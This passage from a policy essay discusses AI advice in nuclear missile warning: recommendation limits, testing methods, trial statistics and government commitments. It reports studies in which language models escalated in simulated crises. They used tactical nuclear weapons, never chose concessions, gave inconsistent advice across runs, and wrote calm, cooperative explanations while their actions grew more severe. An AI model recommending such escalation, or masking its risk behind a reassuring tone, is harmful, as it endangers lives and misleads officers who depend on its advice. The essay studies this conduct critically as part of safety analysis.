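| Argument for restraint | Reasons to think the alarms are false | It may look the same during a real attack |

Giving no recommendations avoids the risk of steering a leader towards a strike. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that decision support may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions and creating an illusion of certainty. Its case is largely theoretical, with comparisons to the alleged use of AI to choose targets in Gaza and Ukraine. But a program that made no recommendations would also withhold harmless advice, such as which switch to check, from officers who have only a few minutes to think of it themselves.

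A program that recommends only verification can still provide that help. Agahi lists verification among the tasks that AI could improve, and Higgins wants leaders always to have independent sources for checking an AI's conclusions. The program could rank possible checks by how much each would change the estimate and how long it would take. Confirming the state of a test switch might take 30 seconds and lower the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to very small. A satellite photograph of a damaged radar might reveal the cause of an outage but arrive hours too late.

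A fixed limit is useful for software that does more than this, or that passes its output directly to other machines. Designers would list the suggestions permitted in degraded conditions, going perhaps as far as calling a conference of commanders. The limit would apply under any of the conditions for abstention, such as receiver noise outside the tested range. Those conditions are facts about the sensors, so higher model confidence would not lift the limit. The limit would bind only the software, and commanders could still order anything within their authority.

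### An algorithm that argues against war

In War on the Rocks, Sankaran argues for the fourth design. He distinguishes two kinds of stress on people in the nuclear chain of command. One comes from having too much information and too little time. Existing warning systems already reduce it by filtering and checking data, and AI might add only small improvements. The other comes from the fear of causing enormous loss of life by mistake. To help with that, he proposes an algorithm that could present the case that no missiles are coming, even when people are terrified that they are.

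The algorithm would test an alert from several perspectives, not just through technical analysis of the sensors. Developers would train it on past false alerts and system failures so that it could quickly compare a new warning with them. Sankaran thinks that if the algorithm found no convincing reason for doubt, this could also reassure leaders that the warning was valid.

One model for such a system is a person who has resisted a false warning, as Petrov did. He said the satellites had reported the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty", but he relied on a feeling that the report was wrong. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* doubts that anyone can know whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion, given that prevailing doctrine probably called for retaliation. A program trained to follow that doctrine might well have recommended retaliating.

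Sankaran is right that a warning system needs a component that checks for innocent explanations, since most of its equipment is designed to detect missiles. The training proposal is weaker because the well-known false alarms are few and had very different causes, including radar echoes from the Moon, a test scenario and a faulty chip. Without examples of real attacks for comparison, a program trained on these false alarms could still be unable to tell them from an attack that looked similar.

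Any program built to argue for one side has another problem. If it makes an equally strong case for a false alarm whether or not an attack is happening, its conclusion has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change anyone's estimate. Its individual points can still be useful, because a claim such as "Both reports passed through computer 1, and nobody has checked its test switch" is true or false regardless of why the program included it. Sankaran's idea is therefore best used to list specific innocent explanations, each with a way to check it, alongside any the program has ruled out. This is very close to verification-only advice, which is the best of the four designs for degraded conditions, with a fixed limit as a backup in case the software does not work as intended.

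### What language models have recommended

The limit would matter more if a language model wrote the advice, because models have often chosen to escalate in simulated crises. The first well-known studies date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play military or foreign-policy decision-makers in simulated conflicts. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation early on. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear actions. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options and found the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

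Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

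GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time pressure. The result is still a reason for caution about missile warning, where every decision has a deadline.

Payne also added accidents, which replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the player who had the accident knew that it was unintended. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, although it had already chosen very aggressive actions each time. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the design because accidents could only escalate a crisis, and happened only after a player had reached the nuclear level. The figures for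 all-out war are therefore weak evidence of what the models would choose.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* gives a milder account of model simulations, which most often produced stalemates, pauses and bargaining. All of Payne's games had a winner, so the rules of a simulation may explain part of the difference. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models and groups of American students the same crisis exercises. The models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but the students escalated too. The models' explanations mostly emphasised cooperation and stability even as their actions became more severe, so an officer could not judge a recommendation's risk from its tone.

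The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. It varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, then put each version to eight models five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

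Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of responses for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The average was 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this variation may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

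The models' inconsistency is at least as worrying as their average choices. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could not tell that asking again might bring the opposite advice. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. A warning message describing an attack in dramatic terms might have a similar effect.

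*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much the set-up can change a model's recommendation. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in a board game, with instructions to win and no possibility of retaliation. Even when their side was certain to win without a strike, several launched nearly every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

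Three of the nuclear studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis games without a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis games with a deadline | Used them in every game |
| Touchent | Last move of a game, with no retaliation possible | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Crisis scenarios with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

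The results in this table indicate that a model's advice about nuclear weapons depends heavily on its instructions, deadlines and available options. No single figure here measures GPT-5.2's general tendency to recommend a nuclear strike, so a buyer would have to test the exact system it planned to use.

None of these nuclear studies tested failed sensors. In Payne's study, accidents changed a player's action, and the opponent received an accurate report of that action without knowing it was unintended. That resembles the Norwegian rocket of 1995 more than the false missile warnings of 1980. Jensen and colleagues left out the option of requesting more information, so their benchmark cannot show whether a model would choose that option before recommending force. The 113-person experiment included a false warning but did not simulate the sensors behind it.

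The closest test of how AI models handle bad data involves ordinary battles. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, then removed information or added contradictory reports. It scored nine models' decisions from zero to one on matters such as timing and the choice of targets, and reports a catastrophic fall in performance when information was systematically missing. The scores measured tactical quality, so they do not show whether bad data made the models more aggressive.

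### Planning before a crisis

Some uses of AI avoid the pressure of a live warning. Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", but insists that "responsible actors cannot cede to a computer the decision to employ" nuclear weapons. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also sees possible benefits in operational planning.

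Current models are better suited to planning because planners can run a scenario hundreds of times, vary the wording and ask experts to challenge the results. They could use a model to explore how an adversary might interpret dispersed bombers, or to help decide in advance what limit to set on recommendations. A plan can still contain a model's errors when a crisis begins and nobody has time to re-examine it. Planners would therefore need to record which assumptions came from a model, just as warning software should record the source of each reading.

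### Would restraint invite an attack?

An adversary who knew about the limit could jam a radar so that the software stopped recommending military action, and then attack. This would be a serious weakness if officers could act only on the software's recommendation. Under the design described here, they could still disperse aircraft or raise the alert themselves. The jamming would cause some confusion and perhaps gain the attacker a few minutes. But if the limit were removed, someone who could feed false data into the system might cause it to recommend a strike.

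If the warning is real, a country may lose the missiles in its silos during those few minutes of checking. No software design can remove this risk, and a government that considers it unacceptable will want faster advice with less checking. The best answer is to depend less on weapons that leaders must use early. Submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack has landed, and the Soviet Union's normal procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, which shows that a government can plan for delay. This answer is weaker for a country that keeps most of its weapons in silos or has its submarines in port. Such a country would gain more safety from making its forces harder to destroy than from getting faster recommendations.

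Some strategists see an advantage in removing human discretion. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Payne describes their earlier experiments, which found that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control. An enemy that believes retaliation is automatic cannot hope that a frightened president will hesitate.

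That may be true, but the same lack of control makes a false alarm far more dangerous. The threat of automated retaliation can deter an enemy, but it cannot prevent false alarms caused by solar storms or faulty chips. Retaliation can also be credible without being fast, because a country whose submarines will survive an attack can take an hour to confirm the attack before responding.

Withholding a recommendation could influence leaders too. An officer used to receiving recommendations may read the absence of one as advice to do nothing, or as a sign that no attack is happening. Offering a list of options does not solve this, because the list also affects the choice. Later in the survey that Slovic and Lin describe, people compared both nuclear strikes side by side. Support for killing two million civilians fell to 5.1 per cent, but combined support for the two strikes rose to 40 per cent.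 Slovic and Lin conclude that the deadlier option made the smaller strike look better, though part of the rise may have come from people who had previously seen only the deadlier strike. Either way, a program that lists several military options and one way to wait is not neutral.

Designers cannot make a display that has no influence, but they can make its silence harder to misread. Whenever the limit is in force, the software should show the same message in the same place, changing only the sensor, the reason and the next check:

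> Radar A is degraded by solar noise. This system does not recommend military action while its data are unreliable. This is not evidence that there is no attack. The next independent check is from radar B at 14:27.

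## How could this behaviour be tested, and what do current rules require?

Testers would have to simulate several sensors failing together in unexpected ways, many times, with and without a simulated attack, to find out whether the software detects the shared fault, widens its estimate and withholds its advice. This is much harder than demonstrating that the software displays the right message. None of the main public commitments on AI in nuclear command requires such tests, because nearly all of them concern the decision to launch.

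### From replays to working crews

The cheapest tests replay old false alarms. Testers could give the software the messages that reached the command posts in June 1980 and check whether it reports that the screens disagree and the sensors show nothing. Complete recordings of the historical cases probably don't exist, so testers would have to reconstruct some of the data. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of Petrov and the 2,020 missiles, so testers should change the numbers, dates and sensor names. Otherwise the model might match the story to those accounts without analysing the data. Testers can also add recordings of ordinary launches and recent solar storms.

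Replays cover only faults that have already happened, so the next step is to corrupt several sensors at once. Testers could raise the noise in two radars eightfold, freeze the satellite picture for 90 seconds, or let simulated attack data into a computer that serves both kinds of sensor. As in crew drills, each fault should appear in some trials with a real attack and in others without one.

Testers then vary the shared cause of the sensor failures. They might use five: solar noise, leaked test data, a computer fault, a broken relay station and jamming. Testing each at three levels of severity, with and without an attack, and with the cause either disclosed to the software or withheld, gives 60 combinations. At least one cause should be new to the software's developers, since they will not have anticipated every real fault.

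Testers can withhold the cause of the sensor failure, for example by setting the solar observatory's feed to "no data" and leaving out any report on the state of the test switch. The software should then widen the range of its estimate, list the missing information and suggest a check. A few minutes later, the testers supply the missing fact and see whether the estimate changes by the right amount.

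Testers can also build pairs of scenarios in which real sensors would report the same thing. In one, missiles are coming, and in the other, somebody has left a test running. The software should give the same uncertain answer to both. If it tells them apart, it has probably learned to recognise some quirk of the simulator, and its good results in other trials become suspect.

The last step is to add people to the test. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a European Leadership Network workshop that offers a starting point. Groups worked through one simulated nuclear crisis three times: first without new technology, then with deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and finally with added warnings about where bias might enter their decisions. Participants tended to trust the AI when it supported their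 existing views and to dismiss it when it did not. The workshop was a discussion around a prototype and lacked measured results that could support firm conclusions. The rounds also came in a fixed order, so practice could explain any improvement.

A test for missile warning could have crews work with the separate sensor displays alone, with the software, and with the software plus its warnings about shared faults. Each crew would need to use the three setups in random order, with a new scenario for each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing operators in conditions close to real use, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.

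### What to measure

A program can do well on any single measure without being useful, so testers need to publish the results together.

| Measure | What testers count | How a useless program could score well |
|---|---|---|
| False confirmation | The software reports a confirmed attack when there is none | Never confirm anything |
| Missed attack | A working sensor has missiles in view, but the software reports no attack | Report every alarm as an attack |
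| Calibration | How well stated probabilities match results | Give the same average figure every time |
| Correct abstention | The software withholds an estimate when the abstention rules apply, and only then | None, if testers count both kinds of error |
| Time to identify the shared fault | Minutes until the software or crew names the right cause | Always name the most common cause |
| Escalatory advice | Any suggestion beyond the agreed limit while data are degraded | Suggest nothing, including useful checks |

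Calibration needs care because the testers decide how many trials contain an attack. If half of them do, software that assumes a peacetime prior of one in a million will seem far too cautious. Testers can avoid this by checking the likelihood ratio. With equal numbers of attack and no-attack trials, results that the software gives a ratio of 100 should come from attack trials about 100 times as often as from no-attack trials.

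Tests should keep timing until the crew has checked the software's answer, because a program that saves one minute of analysis but adds two minutes of checking makes the eight-minute problem worse. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that this checking may use up the time that faster processing saves. The paper gives no measurements, but a comparison of crews with and without the software could provide them.

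Escalatory advice is easier to control than the other measures. Engineers may be able to prove that a short, separate program always blocks forbidden suggestions when it receives a "degraded" signal. They would still have to test whether the signal arrives when it should.

### What 30,000 successful trials show

Amoroso and colleagues also point out that high accuracy in tests does not rule out a rare false detection of incoming missiles. A short calculation shows how many trials it takes to limit that risk. If the software fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95 per cent confidence that p is below one in ten thousand, testers need enough trials that a program failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record:

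(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999, or about 30,000

Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed if no failures occur. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,400. Developers will probably change the software after any failure, and the count should then start again with the new version and new test cases.

A computer can easily run 30,000 trials of the software alone. If people take part and each trial lasts 20 minutes, 30,000 trials would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one crew. A more realistic 300 trials would take 100 hours but could show only that the failure rate is below one in 100.

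A failure rate of one in ten thousand may not be strict enough either. NORAD held about 12 routine missile display conferences a day in the first half of 1980. If the software failed once in every ten thousand conferences, it would fail about every two years and three months.

The total also hides differences between combinations. Dividing 30,000 trials equally among the 60 combinations gives 500 each. Even if the system passes all 500 trials in one combination, its failure rate there could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, and that combination might be an important one, such as a solar storm.

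All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and make 1,000 small variations of each. If all the variations of a scenario succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to only 30 independent ones, and a perfect record rules out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the variations reduces the 30,000 trials to the equivalent of about 2,700, so a perfect record rules out only rates above roughly one in 900.

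A flaw in the simulator is worse because it affects every trial. If the simulator leaves out the way a disturbed ionosphere shifts two radars' readings together, no number of trials will show how the software handles that error. Suppose engineers think there is a one in ten chance that the simulator omits a fault that occurs in one real event in 100 and always makes the software fail. That possibility alone adds one in 1,000 to the expected failure rate, ten times the limit that the trials seemed to establish. Using several simulators from different teams would help, though the teams may make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

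Testers can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on shared faults. About 300 successful trials with such faults would show that the software fails in fewer than one in 100 such cases. If shared faults affect at most one real event in 100, they would add less than one in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. Keeping operating records may be as valuable as running more simulations, because testers need them to estimate how often shared faults occur. NORAD did not keep such records for failed devices before June 1980.

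### Keeping simulated attacks off live screens

A good test programme would generate thousands of realistic simulated attacks. Similar test data reached NORAD's live displays in November 1979, so the test computers should have no connection that can send data to the live system. A one-way link can carry recordings of real sensor data from the live system to the test computers. Every test record should also carry a label that makes live computers reject it, but this is only a second safeguard because a faulty program could remove the label.

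A separate test copy may differ from the system that crews use. For example, it won't reveal that two live cables meet at one relay station. Some final checks must therefore use live equipment, preferably one part at a time, with advance notice to every command post and another source still watching for missiles. The collection of test cases also needs protection, because anyone who stole it would learn which faults cause the software to make errors.

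### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM) as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", including for interpreting large data streams. It is unclear from the statement whether this use includes missile warning.

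American law on this subject concerns what happens after the president decides. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A launch that the president ordered because of a false alarm would satisfy that principle if officers carried it out by hand. The following year's act includes "digital sandboxes" for AI and a framework for assessing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These are general measures for military AI, but the Pentagon could use them to test warning software.

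On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This political commitment between rivals is useful, but it does not cover the information used to make that decision.

France and Britain use broader language. They promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Missile warning clearly informs such decisions, so this commitment covers earlier steps in the decision process. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two countries and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices in 2022. However, human involvement does not guarantee sound data, since people were involved at every command post in June 1980.

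Pakistan joined those three countries in endorsing a 2024 international blueprint on military AI that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. That commitment may mean little in practice. After India fired BrahMos cruise missiles in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one carried a nuclear warhead. Of the checks proposed for a 30-minute missile flight, only the automatic ones would fit into that time.

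For Russia and India, Su and colleagues rely mainly on unofficial evidence. Western studies find broad support among Russian experts for keeping people at the centre of nuclear decisions, and retired Indian officers have called for human oversight. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no public policy to compare. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic, immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system, so mistaking a communications failure for an attack would be especially dangerous.

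### What the United Nations has done

The most detailed international text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which cover more than the launch decision. In the preamble, it also warns of malfunctions, shorter response times and "flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs". But its requests to governments do not mention sensor faults, testing or uncertainty. It urges nuclear states to publish their policies on human control and to share information voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security".

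The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state abstained or opposed it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States had already voted against it in committee. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

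Later meetings have added little on warning data. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, 2026). In June, governments and outside groups held the first UN-hosted discussion devoted to military AI (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons used a UN conference to call on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

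| Commitment or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover degraded warning data? |
|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Statement of policy in law | No, only the execution of a president's decision |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Political commitment | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| French and British policy | Political commitment | Partly, because it covers actions that inform decisions |
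| UN resolution 80/23 | Adopted, not binding | The preamble mentions misleading outputs, but there is no requirement |
| Federation of American Scientists framework | Proposal | Partly, through tests in realistic conditions |
| AI-informed fail-safe reviews | Proposal | They could, if reviewers include shared sensor faults |

Amoroso and colleagues propose extending "meaningful human control" to software that only gives advice. They want a treaty or, failing that, national doctrine and military manuals to require better interface design, clear responsibility and training against automation bias. These requirements would address more of the problem than a rule about launch authority. They would still need measurable standards, because an officer can have full authority over a decision but no way to discover that two sensors share a fault.

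### Reviews and the secrecy problem

The Federation of American Scientists' framework is the more specific of the two main American proposals. Its first part would measure how often a model presents false information under realistic conditions. The second would study operators using the software, and the third would subject both to simulated attacks. Strategic Command would develop the framework with several other agencies, then apply it with the Pentagon's chief AI office. That office and DARPA, the military's research agency, would also join the council that oversees nuclear weapons programmes.

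Strategic Command's knowledge is essential, but it would help judge systems it wants to use. Odom objected to a similar arrangement in 1980. The framework also focuses on false model outputs, human behaviour and security, and would need separate tests of natural faults that affect several sensors.

Fail-safe reviews address the first objection more directly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well nuclear systems prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that take account of AI. Like Kahn, it argues that a "human in the loop" is not enough, and it adds that few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI. A review team would need specialists in each field, with access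 to classified test data and fault records.

Secrecy limits what such a team could publish. If it revealed that solar noise above a certain level defeats a radar's software, an adversary would know how much jamming to use. Governments could publish the test method, the measures and the fact that an independent team had applied them, while keeping the scores secret. Outsiders would have to trust the team, but they could see whether the tests included shared faults and real attacks.

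Verifying another country's practices is harder still. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer questioned an alert or clicked through it. Even an inspector who examined the software could not be sure the same version would be running the next day. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons. Commitments to human control are still worth having because they can shape a country's own training and purchasing, but a rival cannot safely rely on them in a crisis.

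### Could countries share warning data?

Another country's sensors could supply observations that did not pass through the same computers. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to share early warning data, and in 2000 they signed an agreement for a joint centre in Moscow, which never opened. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in 2026, so the two countries now have fewer regular contacts to build such an exchange on.

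Shared data would be most useful when a third country launched a missile, or when a harmless rocket looked threatening, as in 1995. They would be much less useful if the country supplying them was the suspected attacker, because it could send false data. The receiving country could check the data against its own sensors during routine launches, but years of accurate data would not rule out a false message later.

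Both sides would also worry about what the data revealed, since a precise track shows how well a radar works and a missing one shows a gap in its coverage. They could start with less sensitive information, such as advance notice of launches, solar measurements and delayed reports on the causes of past false alarms. Launch notices would need to reach the radar operators directly, which Norway's notice in 1995 did not. Live reports of sensor failures would be more valuable in a crisis, but they would show an adversary when the system was weakest.
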